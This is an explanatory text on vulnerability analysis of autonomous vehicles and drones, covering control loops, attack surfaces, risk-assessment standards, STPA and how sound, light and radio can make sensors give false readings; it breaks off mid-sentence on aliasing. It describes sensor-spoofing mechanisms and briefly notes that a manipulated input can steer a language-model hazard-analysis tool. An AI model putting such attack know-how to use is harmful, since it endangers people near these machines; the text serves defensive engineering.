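# Cyber-physical vulnerability analysis of autonomous systems

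## Autonomous machines as cyber-physical systems: the control loop, attack surfaces and threat models

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software and physical processes continuously affect each other through sensors and actuators. Actuators are the parts, such as motors and brakes, that turn commands into force or motion. Self-driving vehicles, drones and mobile robots fit the definition, and so do power grids and chemical plants. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security Knowledge Area* (Cardenas, 2021) credits Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation with coining the term in 2006 so that researchers in water, transport and energy could work on their common problems.

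Vulnerability analysis of an autonomous machine means finding ways someone could make it behave dangerously and assessing how much each one matters. Much of this work is ordinary computer security. But an attacker can also interfere with the machine from outside its computers, using light, sound or radio waves, and the attack may cause a collision or a fall.

Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish autonomous machines from automated ones by their ability to make independent decisions. An automated machine works through a predefined set of tasks, while an autonomous one adapts to unforeseen changes. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and AI as one means of carrying it out, so a vehicle that runs entirely on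 hand-written rules, without machine learning, can be autonomous.

### A delivery van and its control loop

This section uses an unmanned van that delivers parcels in a city as its example. Companies already run such vehicles commercially. Sia (2026), in *Zelos Secures Singapore's First RoboVan Commercial Operating License*, reports that the manufacturer Zelos has announced this licence, and Browning (2026), in *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets*, describes a Chinese competitor that has raised nearly $400 million to expand abroad. The example van carries a camera, a LiDAR (which measures distances with laser pulses), a satellite navigation receiver and an inertial unit (which measures acceleration and rotation). A radio link connects it to a remote operator, and computers control the steering and the brakes.

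The van drives by repeating a control loop in which it senses, estimates its own position, perceives its surroundings, plans and acts. Autoware, an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles, has roughly this structure, and its documentation shows which stage feeds which.

Sensing turns light into images, laser echoes into a cloud of distance points, satellite signals into a position fix, and the van's own motion into rates of rotation. These data do not yet identify objects, such as a lorry, or locate the van on a map.

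Estimation uses sensor data, a stored map and feedback from the wheels and steering to calculate the van's position, heading and speed. Autoware matches laser scans against the map and combines the result with satellite and inertial data. This is sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the machine's position or surroundings. Engineers use it because the sensors fail in different ways. A satellite fix can jump when the van is between tall buildings, while an inertial unit gives smooth readings whose small errors add up over time.

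Perception takes in the images, the laser points, the map and the position estimate, and passes on a list of objects, such as a stationary lorry 30 metres ahead with a cyclist coming up beside it. Planning takes that list, the map and the destination, and passes on a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Here the van should slow down, let the cyclist through and then pull out. Learned models are entering this stage. According to Autoware's *Architecture design*, version 2.0 adds AI planning alongside rule-based planning, with generators that propose trajectories and a selector that checks them and picks one. In release 2.0.0 the selector does not run yet, and the user chooses a single generator at launch.

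To act, a controller compares the trajectory with the van's estimated position and speed, then sends commands to the steering and brakes. The van's movement changes what its sensors measure, and the cycle begins again.

Because of this feedback, an error can cause unwanted motion while every display looks normal. If a false satellite signal shifts the position estimate half a metre to the left, the controller steers right until the estimate is in the middle of the lane. The van is then half a metre too far right, although its software shows it on course.

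### Drones have less time

A van that detects that its sensor data may be unreliable can usually brake to a standstill, which is often safe. A multicopter in the air has no equivalent option, because it stays level only by constantly correcting its motor speeds.

PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, uses nested control loops. The position controller converts a desired and an estimated position into a desired tilt and thrust. The attitude controller turns the desired tilt into desired rates of rotation. According to PX4's *Multicopter PID Tuning Guide (Manual/Advanced)*, the innermost loop, the rate controller, compares those rates with the gyroscope's measurements and issues torque commands, which a mixer converts into a thrust for each motor. PX4's *Parameter Reference* gives this loop a default rate of 400 Hz, or one cycle every 2.5 milliseconds. The main position and attitude estimator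 updates only every 10 milliseconds.

In the innermost control path, gyroscope readings go through only calibration, bias correction and noise filters before reaching the rate controller. A false reading can therefore reach the motors before the slower estimator has compared it with data from the other sensors.

Late sensor readings are dangerous too. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) tested slowed sensor updates in the simulator of ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot. Below 200 Hz, the simulated drone became unstable but continued its mission; below 150 Hz, it crashed. Even without an attacker, a one-millisecond difference in control delay can noticeably affect flight, according to PX4's *filter tuning* guide. A security check that causes no noticeable delay on an office computer may therefore be too slow for a drone's control loop.

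### Attack surface and threat model

A machine's attack surface is the set of all physical and digital points where an adversary can influence it. Cardenas marks eight such points on a general control system. The right-hand column lists the corresponding points on the van.

| Point of attack | What the attacker does | On the van |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Supplies false readings | Forged satellite signals shift the position estimate |
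| Path from sensor to controller | Delays or blocks readings | The planner works from an old camera image |
| Controller | Issues wrong commands | Altered driving software steers towards the kerb |
| Path from controller to actuator | Delays or blocks commands | A braking command arrives too late |
| Actuator | Makes it act differently from the command | The brake unit applies less force than the controller asked for |
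| Physical process | Damages the machine or its surroundings | Somebody cuts a brake line |
| Path to the supervisor | Delays or blocks communication | Radio interference cuts off the remote operator |
| Supervision and configuration | Impersonates or takes over the supervisor | An intruder sends commands in the operator's name |

The forged satellite signals are an example of spoofing, which means making a sensor or receiver report something plausible but false. An attacker who can produce the physical signal that a sensor picks up can spoof the sensor without any hacking.

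Nobody can defend all eight points against everyone, so an analysis also needs a threat model, which states what an adversary is assumed to know, be able to reach and want. Without one, calling the van secure means little. A parcel thief who can touch the parked van but knows nothing about its software calls for quite different defences from a former employee who still has the operator's passwords and wants to embarrass the company.

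Keyless car entry shows how an attacker can exploit a wrong assumption. The car unlocks if it can exchange the right coded messages with the key fob, on the assumption that a fob within radio range must be close by. Hamad and colleagues describe a relay attack in which the attacker places devices between the fob and the car to pass the messages along. Researchers drove a car away this way while its key was several hundred metres off, without breaking the encryption. The car checked that the messages were genuine, but it also needed to check how far they had travelled.

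### Flaws, weaknesses, limits and faults

When the van does something dangerous, the cause may lie in one of four quite different places, and each calls for a different repair.

A software flaw is a mistake in a program or its design. For instance, the van's radio program might accept a steering command without checking who sent it. The manufacturer can correct this with an update.

A physical sensor weakness comes from how the sensor responds to its surroundings. Cardenas cites researchers who disturbed a drone's gyroscope with loudspeakers. If the van's inertial unit has the same weakness, sound at the roadside could make it register a turn while the van drives straight. A software update cannot change how the gyroscope responds to sound, but shielding, better filters and comparison with other sensors can reduce the effect.

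A performance limit is a condition in which the system does its task badly although no part is broken or hacked. For example, the perception software can miss a pedestrian in a dark coat when low evening sun shines into the van's camera, even though the camera and software both work as designed.

An accidental fault is a breakdown without an adversary: water gets into a connector and the LiDAR stops sending data.

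These causes overlap. An attacker can deliberately exploit a performance limit, for example by blinding the camera with a lamp as the sun might do by accident. Attacks differ from accidents mainly because somebody chooses the time and place, which can invalidate the probability calculations used in safety engineering. Suppose the van carries two satellite receivers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. But a single forged signal can deceive both receivers at once, so the second adds almost no protection against this attack. Cardenas argues more generally that traditional protections assume independent, non-malicious failures, and that the easiest way for an adversary to bypass them is to exploit a wrong assumption.

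### Why securing the computers is not enough

A forged signal could shift the van's position estimate by half a metre even if the software had no errors, every internal message carried a valid signature and no intruder had ever got in. The forged signal enters through the antenna, as a genuine one would, and the software then responds correctly to a false measurement. Signatures on the internal messages prove only that the measurement came from the genuine receiver. Hamad and colleagues conclude that many sensor vulnerabilities cannot be fixed at the data level, and that the machine needs checks on the physical signal itself.

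An attack on an autonomous machine can also cause harm that cannot be reversed, such as a van hitting a cyclist, whereas an office that loses files to an intruder can restore them from a backup. One unwanted steering command at the wrong time may be enough. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, shows how much damage a narrow change can do. As Cardenas describes it, the worm sent wrong speeds to the motors of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and altered the data that came back from the controllers, so that the operators did not notice. The centrifuges broke down, and the plant had to keep replacing them.

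Some standard computer security measures can create hazards. Cardenas mentions a power plant that shut down because a computer rebooted after a security patch. A van moving at 50 km/h would travel about 14 metres for every second its driving computer took to restart. A strict lock on the van's manual controls might also prevent a fire crew from moving it when necessary.

Ordinary security is still necessary, since several of the eight attack points are ordinary computers and networks. Defenders can also use the laws of physics to detect attacks. A two-tonne van cannot jump ten metres sideways, so a monitor that uses the laws of motion can reject a position report showing such a jump. Early papers in the field proposed detecting intrusions by checking a system's physical behaviour against a model of its expected dynamics, although a patient attacker will try to stay within what the model allows.

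### How far a human is involved

The remote operator is also part of the system, and their role can change from one street to the next. The Department of Defense guidebook distinguishes three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the machine recommends an action and a person must approve or reject it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and intervenes when necessary. With the human out of the loop, the machine decides and acts without oversight.

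One machine may use all three. The guidebook describes a ground vehicle, much like the van, that drives itself on clear roads but pulls over when it detects a construction crew. It then signals a control room, and a remote operator steers it through the roadworks before it resumes driving itself. An operator who monitors a dozen vans is on the loop for all of them, and also in the loop for the one waiting for permission to pass a lorry. If a van enters a tunnel without radio coverage, its operator is out of the loop, regardless of the company's rules.

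An attacker who blocks the radio link therefore changes the level of human involvement without altering the driving software. The guidebook calls for testing the transitions between levels and the cases in which the system relies on a human to intervene and nobody does.

### From sewage pumps to delivery vans

The field grew out of industrial control. According to Cardenas, the first publicly reported attack on a supervisory control system took place in 2000 in Maroochy Shire, Australia, where a contractor who wanted a permanent job used commercial radios and stolen software to disguise a laptop as a pumping station. Over three months, the contractor released more than 750,000 gallons of untreated sewage into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Between 2006 and 2009, after the term "cyber-physical systems" had come into use, researchers in control theory, embedded systems and computer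 security began to explain why these systems needed more than the usual protections. The Stuxnet attack greatly strengthened their case in 2010. In December 2015, attackers cut off power in Ukraine by manually sending malicious commands through remote access. Another attack cut off power there in 2016, using malware called Industroyer to automate much of the work. In 2017, investigators in the Middle East found Triton, malware aimed at the safety systems meant to shut a plant down before an accident. Confirmed attacks of this kind were still few when Cardenas wrote.

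In the 2010s, researchers rather than criminals drew attention to the vulnerability of cars. In 2010 a team from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed that a device plugged into a car's internal network could disable its brakes, and in 2011 the same group broke into a car remotely. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over its mobile data connection while a journalist drove it on a motorway, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Defences also advanced. A programme of the US defence research agency DARPA built a quadcopter around seL4, a small operating-system core with machine-checked proofs of its security properties. Current research covers every level of autonomous systems, from physical signals to fleets of cooperating vehicles, but the coverage is uneven. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) notes that research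 on drones has concentrated on software, radio protocols and satellite spoofing, and has largely neglected attacks that disturb the flight controller's hardware, for example through its supply voltage. Unlike the cars in the older demonstrations, the delivery van has no driver who might notice a problem and react.

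## Mapping an attack surface, from unacceptable losses to attack paths

The eight points of attack on the delivery van show where an adversary could interfere, but not how much each one matters. An intruder who gets in over the radio link might copy a list of parcels or stop the van from braking. To map an attack surface, analysts connect each point of entry with the harm that could follow. Some methods start from the machine's parts and work towards the harm, while others start from an unacceptable loss and work back to its causes. The starting point affects what analysts notice, as the example of the van failing to brake for a pedestrian shows.

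### Threat analysis and risk assessment

The car industry's standard for this work is ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). It covers a vehicle's electronic systems from the first concept to decommissioning, and its central procedure is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The standard's 2020 draft divides TARA into seven steps: identifying assets, identifying threat scenarios, rating impact, analysing attack paths, rating their feasibility, determining the risk and deciding what to do about it.

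For the van, the analysts first list the assets, meaning the parts, data and functions that could cause damage if someone interfered with them. The braking command is an asset because it has to arrive unaltered and on time. The analysts then write a damage scenario in which the van hits a pedestrian because the braking command is missing, late or too weak. A threat scenario describes what an adversary does to bring this about, such as suppressing messages on the van's internal network. One threat scenario can lead to several damage scenarios, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026). The paper also mentions STRIDE (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege) as a checklist that helps analysts find threats.

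Rating the impact is easy here, since a dead pedestrian belongs at the top of any scale. The harder work is to find the attack paths, which are the sequences of steps by which someone could carry out the threat, and to rate how feasible each one is. The standard's feasibility scale runs from very low to high. One way to apply it is to estimate the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attacker would need. An analyst might rate four paths for the van like this:

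| Attack path | Feasibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steal an operator's password and order the van to drive on | Medium | Passwords leak, but the van may still stop by itself |
| Plant altered perception software through the update system | Very low | The attacker needs the manufacturer's signing key |
| Attach a device to the parked van's network and suppress braking messages | Low | The attacker needs physical access and must know the message format |
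| Blind the camera and deceive the LiDAR at a crossing | Low | A lamp is cheap, but the LiDAR is harder to deceive |

Impact and feasibility together determine the risk. The company can then remove the risk, reduce it, share it (for example, with an insurer), or accept it.

Analysts often draw the paths as an attack tree, with the adversary's goal at the top and the steps towards it on the branches below. At an OR branch any one step is enough, so the branch is as feasible as its easiest step. At an AND branch the adversary needs every step, so the branch is at most as feasible as its hardest step. With *f* for feasibility:

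*f*(A or B) = max(*f*(A), *f*(B))

*f*(A and B) ≤ min(*f*(A), *f*(B))

The last path in the table is an AND branch. Blinding the camera alone might rate high, but the attacker must also defeat the LiDAR, which lowers the path's rating to low. If a perception engineer then tells the analysts that the software discards laser echoes the camera does not confirm, blinding the camera is enough, and they raise the rating to high even though the van itself has not changed.

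The industry is trying to make such ratings more useful. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, describes two additions in a planned companion document. A "targeted attack feasibility" specifies how hard an attack should be once the protections are in place, so that a carmaker can tell a supplier how strong the protection should be. A "cybersecurity assurance level" sets how thoroughly engineers must work on a part, based on the possible impact and the attacker's way in. In December 2025, Wooderson expected the document to be published in early 2026, but still listed one open problem, which was how a single definition of the levels could suit every tier of the supply chain. Both additions use analysts' judgements as input, so a wrong rating would carry through to the supplier's contract.

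### What UN Regulation 155 requires

Manufacturers of road vehicles are also legally required to assess these risks. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets the cybersecurity conditions for approving a new type of vehicle in the countries that apply it. It covers road vehicles from motorcycles to lorries, and trailers, if they have at least one electronic control unit, so it applies to the delivery van but not to drones or warehouse robots.

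A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the set of processes by which it handles these risks during development, production and the years when the vehicles are on the road. The certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer also needs approval for each vehicle type, which requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment of the vehicle's elements and their interactions with each other and with external systems. The manufacturer must consider every threat in an annex to the regulation, protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies, and test the protections. The authority must refuse approval if any of this is missing. Afterwards the manufacturer has to keep the assessment current, which matters for a van that receives new software, and report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

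ISO/SAE 21434 appears in the regulation only in a footnote, as an example of what the authority's experts should know. A manufacturer may use another method.

The approval authority also tests the vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated as high. If the manufacturer mistakenly rates the camera attack as low risk, its engineers spend little effort on it, and the authority is less likely to test it.

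The annex does include physical attacks, such as forged satellite navigation messages, interference with sensors, and a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. The protections it pairs with them are less convincing. It says the vehicle should verify that satellite messages are authentic and unaltered. To counter interference with sensors, it calls for security controls on systems with remote access, which would not protect a camera from a lamp aimed at it. The manufacturer must find another protection where a listed one is insufficient, so for many sensor attacks the regulation depends on what the manufacturer's own engineers know.

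In 2026 several governments wanted changes to UN R155. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks UN vehicle rules, lists a British paper from April about companies that operate automated vehicles they did not build. The regulation requires a manufacturer to manage risks from its suppliers, but an operator is a customer. If intruders took over the operator's control room, the van might obey their requests, and the regulation doesn't define who has to manage that risk. In May, Germany asked what should happen to a manufacturer's risk-management duties when it goes out of business, which is a possibility for young robovan companies. A July proposal for a further supplement, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), concerns transformed vehicles. Under this proposal, a firm that adds powered parcel lockers to an approved van would need a new approval unless it had clear evidence that the original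 one remained valid.

Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the standard's second edition to begin in 2026 and take three years or more. The new edition will keep the present scope and refer to other standards for external systems. The remote operator's control room will therefore remain outside that scope, although people there can influence whether the van brakes.

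### Starting from the loss: STPA

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from an unacceptable loss, such as a pedestrian's death. They treat safety as a control problem and ask how the machine and the people around it could give a wrong command, or fail to give a necessary one, even if every part works. The Department of Defense guidebook describes STPA in four steps, based on a 2018 handbook by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas.

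First, the analysts define the losses, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would prevent the hazards. For the van, the loss is an injured or dead pedestrian. The hazard is that the van comes too close to a pedestrian, and the constraint is that it must keep a safe distance.

The second step is to draw who controls what. The remote operator can permit the van to proceed. The driving computer commands the brake unit, which slows the wheels. Feedback travels the other way, with wheel speeds and sensor data going to the driving computer and video to the operator.

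In the third step, the analysts take each command in the drawing and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action, which for the braking command could be:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example on the van |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The driving computer does not brake while a pedestrian is crossing |
| Giving the command | It brakes hard on an icy bend, and the van slides towards people on the pavement |
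| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It brakes half a second late, and at 50 km/h the van travels 7 metres further before slowing |
| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | It releases the brakes when a parked car hides the pedestrian, who is still crossing |

The fourth step is to look for reasons the van might release the brakes too soon. The perception software might delete its record of a pedestrian whom no sensor has detected for a second. Or the van might ask the operator for help, and the operator, watching video delayed by two seconds, might see an empty crossing and tell the van to go. These causes lead to specific requirements, such as that the van should ignore permission based on an old image.

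The security version, STPA-Sec, has the same structure. *MISSION AWARE* (Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a shift from unintentional to intentional disruptions. An attacker who slows down the video link could create the situation in which the operator approves a dangerous move, without sending the van any false commands.

An analyst using TARA would probably have missed that case. The analyst would list the braking command as an asset and look for ways to alter or block it, but here the computer sends the command correctly and then withdraws it with the operator's approval. TARA also wouldn't cover the low evening sun that keeps the camera from detecting a pedestrian, because the sun is not an adversary. Both causes fit naturally into the fourth step of STPA.

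An STPA report might list "the driving computer receives a forged message" without showing whether the van's radio software accepts forged messages. A TARA team would follow the path from the stolen password or the network socket and estimate how hard each step is. STPA also does not rank scenarios by priority, so a company with money for three fixes would not know which three to choose. Analysts can combine the two methods by collecting scenarios with STPA, then using attack paths and feasibility ratings for those that an adversary could bring about.

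### Fifty issues before a flight test

The best-documented use of STPA on a machine with a learned controller comes from the US Air Force. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) reports on the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft that machine-learning agents first flew in July 2023. Engineers had trained the agents in simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. The aircraft and the agents came from separate programmes.

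Bowers and Thomas explain the method with an imagined landing. The aircraft has too little fuel to break off its approach and try again. It cannot measure the crosswind on the runway, so it infers one from its own sideways drift at altitude and aborts. The remote operator, who has a report of calm air on the ground, expects a landing and does not force one until it is too late. Every component works as designed, so a search for broken parts would not uncover the danger.

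For the real aircraft, the analysts assumed that the neural network could do anything at any time, rather than trying to explain it, and asked whether the safeguards around it would be enough. Software limiters kept each command within a permitted range but did not prevent unsafe combinations of permitted commands. They also ignored earlier commands, so the network could have made the aircraft swing back and forth more and more violently. The remote pilot's display could show "autonomy mode" when the network was not in control. According to MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, confusion over who was flying could have led to catastrophe, and a scripted manoeuvre for safely handing the aircraft back to the pilot introduced its own risks.

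The Department of Defense guidebook reports that the team found 50 further safety-critical issues in total, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. The team did this after the mandatory airworthiness and safety assessments, which had left all 50 issues unresolved. This is good evidence that STPA adds something to those assessments, but weaker evidence that it is better than other methods, because nobody gave the same experts the same number of days to search in another way. The work took three sessions of four, five and two days, the first two including training, and a new review of that length might have found some of the issues without STPA.

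The team made the 49 changes after the aircraft's design was fixed, so they often had to change what people did during the test instead of changing the machine. Bowers and Thomas call some of these fixes "band-aids" and recommend doing STPA during design.

### Matching the design against known flaws

Analysts can start before the machine is built if they have a model of its design. In their second paper, *A Model-Based Approach to Security Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues (2018) search public databases for flaws in the parts named in a design. They cite estimates from the defence community that 70 to 80 per cent of the decisions affecting safety and security are made in the early concept stage.

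The analysts first describe every component under seven headings: operating system, device name, hardware, firmware, software, communication and entry points. A satellite receiver, for example, might have no operating system, a particular chipset, three kinds of wired connection and one entry point, its radio antenna. The analysts then search for these terms in three linked databases. CVE lists reported flaws in specific products, CWE groups flaws into general types of weakness, and CAPEC describes common patterns of attack. A match in CVE leads to the more general CWE and CAPEC entries, which help when the team replaces one chipset with another that may have the same type of weakness.

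The model needs more detail than "GPS receiver" for the search to return much of use, but nobody can keep it up to date if it contains every driver and version number. Bakirtzis and colleagues also warn that no single database covers everything relevant to a cyber-physical system.

Physical weaknesses are especially easy to miss in a search of vulnerability databases, because each CVE entry records a specific flaw in a specific product. A receiver that accepts a well-made false satellite signal is working as designed, so nobody may have reported it as flawed. An empty search result means only that the databases hold no matching report, which is weak evidence of security for a new or rarely studied component.

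### Mission Aware

A database search may also return far too many results, including flaws that could never affect the machine's mission. Mission Aware, the method in the 2017 paper by Bakirtzis and colleagues, addresses this by combining the search with STPA-Sec. The paper's example is a small drone that photographs enemy activity for military commanders.

The analysts begin with a structured discussion called the War Room, where commanders, operators, designers and security experts say what the mission must achieve and which outcomes are unacceptable. For the reconnaissance drone, the worst outcome was losing people or equipment because information was missing or wrong. Losing the drone itself mattered little, and even its capture was acceptable if it had already sent its pictures. The participants considered attacks that block communication the greatest threat, since an enemy would have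 little time to prepare anything more elaborate.

STPA-Sec then turns these statements into losses, hazards and unsafe control actions. The analysts put the results into a model with three layers, each a graph of nodes and arrows: the mission's requirements (*R*), the system's functions (*F*) and its physical and software structure (*Σ*). A fourth graph, the mission specification *S*, joins the layers and keeps only the nodes that bear on the mission:

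*V*<sub>S</sub> ⊆ *V*<sub>R</sub> ∪ *V*<sub>F</sub> ∪ *V*<sub>Σ</sub>

where *V* stands for the nodes of a graph. Only components that appear in *S* need a security check, which can save much work, although in the worst case every component appears there.

The analysts next search the databases for each remaining component and discard the entries that do not apply. An attack chain is a path through the structure, *v*₀ → *v*₁ → … → *v*ₙ, along which known attacks apply. In the example, one chain leads from the satellite receiver to the flight controller's processor. An impact trace continues upwards through *S* from the compromised component to a loss. In the example, it runs from the flight control system through a control action and a safety constraint to the hazard of losing control in an unacceptable area, and then to the loss of secret technology or of people and equipment. The analysis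 singled out the satellite receiver, radio and camera subsystems. The list might have been different for the same drone on a different mission.

The results for the satellite receiver also show where the method can go wrong. The two matching flaws were in the Android operating system, and Bakirtzis and colleagues kept them on the cautious assumption that a badly configured drone might be open to them. The evidence they list for the receiver does not include a forged satellite signal. The trace from the receiver ends in the loss of the drone or its secrets and never reaches the loss that the commanders ranked first, even though the War Room had named the receiver as critical because a false position would attach the photographs to the wrong place. A trace can follow only the arrows that someone has drawn, and it does not give the size of the error or the conditions under which the loss occurs.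 Analysts need error propagation graphs for that.

The example was an exercise, in which groups played the parts of commanders, designers and analysts.

### Flaws between engineering domains

Specialists can each do their own analysis correctly and still leave a flaw in the combined design. *Eliminating Inter-Domain Vulnerabilities in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ruchkin, Rao and colleagues, 2015) describes a self-driving car that follows another car and has to decide when to brake. It measures the distance with a LiDAR and by exchanging positions with the other car over the radio, and it measures its own speed with a speedometer and satellite navigation. The adversary can falsify the radio and satellite data but cannot reach the LiDAR or the speedometer.

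Three teams examine the design. Reliability engineers work out which sensors may fail. Security engineers work out which sensors an adversary can falsify. Control engineers show that the car brakes safely, on the assumption that at least half the working sensors for each quantity are trustworthy. The assumption holds when everything works, but not in fog:

| Situation | Working distance sensors | Working speed sensors | At least half trustworthy? |
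|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | LiDAR, radio | Speedometer, satellite | Yes |
| Fog disables the LiDAR | Radio | Speedometer, satellite | No |
| The radio fails | LiDAR | Speedometer, satellite | Yes |
| The speedometer fails | LiDAR, radio | Satellite | No |

In fog, the share of distance sensors that the adversary can falsify rises from half to all. The adversary only has to wait for fog and then report the car ahead as farther away than it is, which makes the following car brake too late. The reliability engineers knew about the fog and the security engineers knew about the radio, but the control engineers' proof accounted for neither. In an attack tree, fog removes one of the two steps from an AND branch.

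Adding sensors to protect against breakdowns can make the car more vulnerable to attack. If the radio often fails and the reliability engineers add a second one, only one of the car's three distance sensors is trustworthy, and the share an adversary could control rises from a half to two thirds.

Ruchkin and colleagues propose that each team write down its inputs, outputs, assumptions and guarantees as a formal contract, which software can check against the others. The reliability team, for instance, assumes that failures are independent: for any two components, the probability that one fails given that the other has failed is at most slightly higher than its ordinary probability of failing,

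P(A fails | B has failed) ≤ P(A fails) + ε

with ε as a small tolerance. The security team assumes that some sensors can fail together, because of an attack or the weather. Once both assumptions are on paper, the conflict is visible.

The software verified only some simple guarantees of the reliability and security analyses. It could not yet handle the assumptions about probabilities or, more importantly, the control engineers' assumption that half the sensors are trustworthy, so the researchers had to reason through the central example themselves. Writing contracts also takes skill in formal logic. A manufacturer could still get much of the benefit by making a table like the one above, listing every failure and which sensors remain after it.

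### Analysts, judgements and language models

The results of all these methods depend on who takes part. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the quality of STPA results can vary widely with the analysts' experience of the method and the participation of people who know the machine. Bowers and Thomas advise at least five days for a detailed analysis, preferably in person, with testers, operators and system experts present. Feasibility ratings also depend on who takes part, but this is harder to notice because a word like "low" in a table looks like a measurement.

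The guidebook also lists STPA's inability to produce probabilities directly as a limitation. This is a disadvantage when analyzing accidental faults, but it matters less for attacks because past frequencies are a poor guide to what an adversary will do. Analysts still have to decide what to fix first, and a rough feasibility rating with written reasons helps them more than no ranking, provided they revise it when the reasons change.

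Researchers are now using language models to do part of this work. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built a free tool in which language models complete STPA tasks, and report high accuracy on STPA models from real projects. Agreement with existing analyses would show that a tool can save time, but not that it can find hazards the human analysts overlooked. On the attack side, *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) aims to automate risk assessment for individual vehicle functions, and *STAF* (2025) uses language models to generate security tests from attack trees. Tests are a useful complement to feasibility ratings because a path that an analyst called infeasible may turn out to work.

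A tool of this kind can itself fail or be attacked. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to its authors' own hazard-analysis tool, treating the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the model, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a manipulated system description that steered the analysis. The paper derives 29 principles for the tool from these hazards and ties each principle to a specific check in the tool's code. The manipulated description is the most worrying hazard for a company that analyses its vans this way, because someone who removed the remote operator from the description before the analysis began could keep the delayed video out of the results.

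## Sensors: how physical signals produce false measurements

Sensors respond to physical signals that their datasheets do not list. Sound can shake the sensing element of a gyroscope, and a few centimetres of wire can pick up radio waves like an antenna. Analysts who do not know this will leave attacks that use these signals out of a risk assessment or rate such attacks as infeasible.

The gyroscope in the delivery van's inertial unit contains a tiny silicon mass that vibrates on springs. When the van turns, the mass also shifts sideways, and a transducer converts this shift into a small voltage. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, and a filter removes frequencies that a turning vehicle could not produce. The digitiser, or analogue-to-digital converter, then measures the voltage at regular intervals. The driving computer receives only these measurements and cannot determine from them whether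 a turn or a loudspeaker moved the mass.

### Intended and unintended responses

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, describe the intended behaviour of each stage as a function *y* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the incoming signal and *y* the output. They call every other response out-of-band. A microphone, built for sounds between 20 Hz and 20 kHz, has both kinds of out-of-band response:

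| Response | Notation | In a microphone |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | *f*(*x*) | Speech produces a recording of speech |
| To the right kind of signal, outside the designed range | *f*′(*x*) | Ultrasound that nobody can hear produces a recording of speech |
| To another kind of energy | *g*(*z*) | A laser beam of varying brightness produces a recording of speech |

An attack works only if a chain of energy conversions turns the attacker's signal into a voltage. The laser, for example, heats the microphone's membrane, the heat moves the membrane, and the movement produces the voltage. An analyst can therefore look for unpublished attacks, which a search of vulnerability databases would miss, by considering which kinds of energy might reach each part of a sensor. Heat changes the behaviour of many amplifiers, for instance, but Xiao and colleagues found no attack that exploits this, probably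 because heat is hard to send over a distance and slow to take effect.

### From a vibration to a false turn

Resonance affects the transducer. A mass on springs has a frequency at which weak pushes build up into a large movement, and in many gyroscopes and accelerometers sound or ultrasound can supply those pushes. The transducer then puts out an oscillating voltage,

*g*(*z*) = *A* cos(2π*ft* + φ)

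where *f* is the frequency of the sound, *A* the strength of the response and φ its starting point in the cycle.

Radio waves usually enter through the wiring. A conductor picks them up best when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long, so a 10 cm cable is most sensitive at around 750 MHz. The moving parts of a silicon gyroscope are only micrometres across, which is probably why ordinary radio interference rarely affects them directly.

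The amplifier can turn an oscillation into a steady error, for example by saturating, which means that its output stays constant once the input exceeds some maximum. Suppose a voltage swings evenly between −2 and +2 volts, averaging zero. If the amplifier cuts off everything above +1 volt, the average falls to about −0.22 volts. A filter that later removes the oscillation will pass this average on as if it were a measurement.

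Nonlinearity has a similar effect at lower strengths. No amplifier's output is exactly proportional to its input, so engineers describe it with a series:

*f*′(*x*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + …

If the input is *x* = *A* cos(2π*ft*), the squared term equals

*a*₂*A*²/2 + (*a*₂*A*²/2) cos(4π*ft*)

and its first part is constant. With two input frequencies, the squared term also contains their difference. Tones at 30 and 31 kHz, both inaudible, produce one at 1 kHz, which is how ultrasound can become speech in a recording.

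A filter weakens unwanted frequencies but does not eliminate them. If it reduces a 1-volt interference signal by a factor of 1,000, the remaining millivolt may be as large as the genuine signal from a sensitive transducer.

Aliasing occurs in the digitiser. A digitiser that takes *f*ₛ samples a second can correctly represent only frequencies below *f*ₛ/2. A higher frequency *f* appears as

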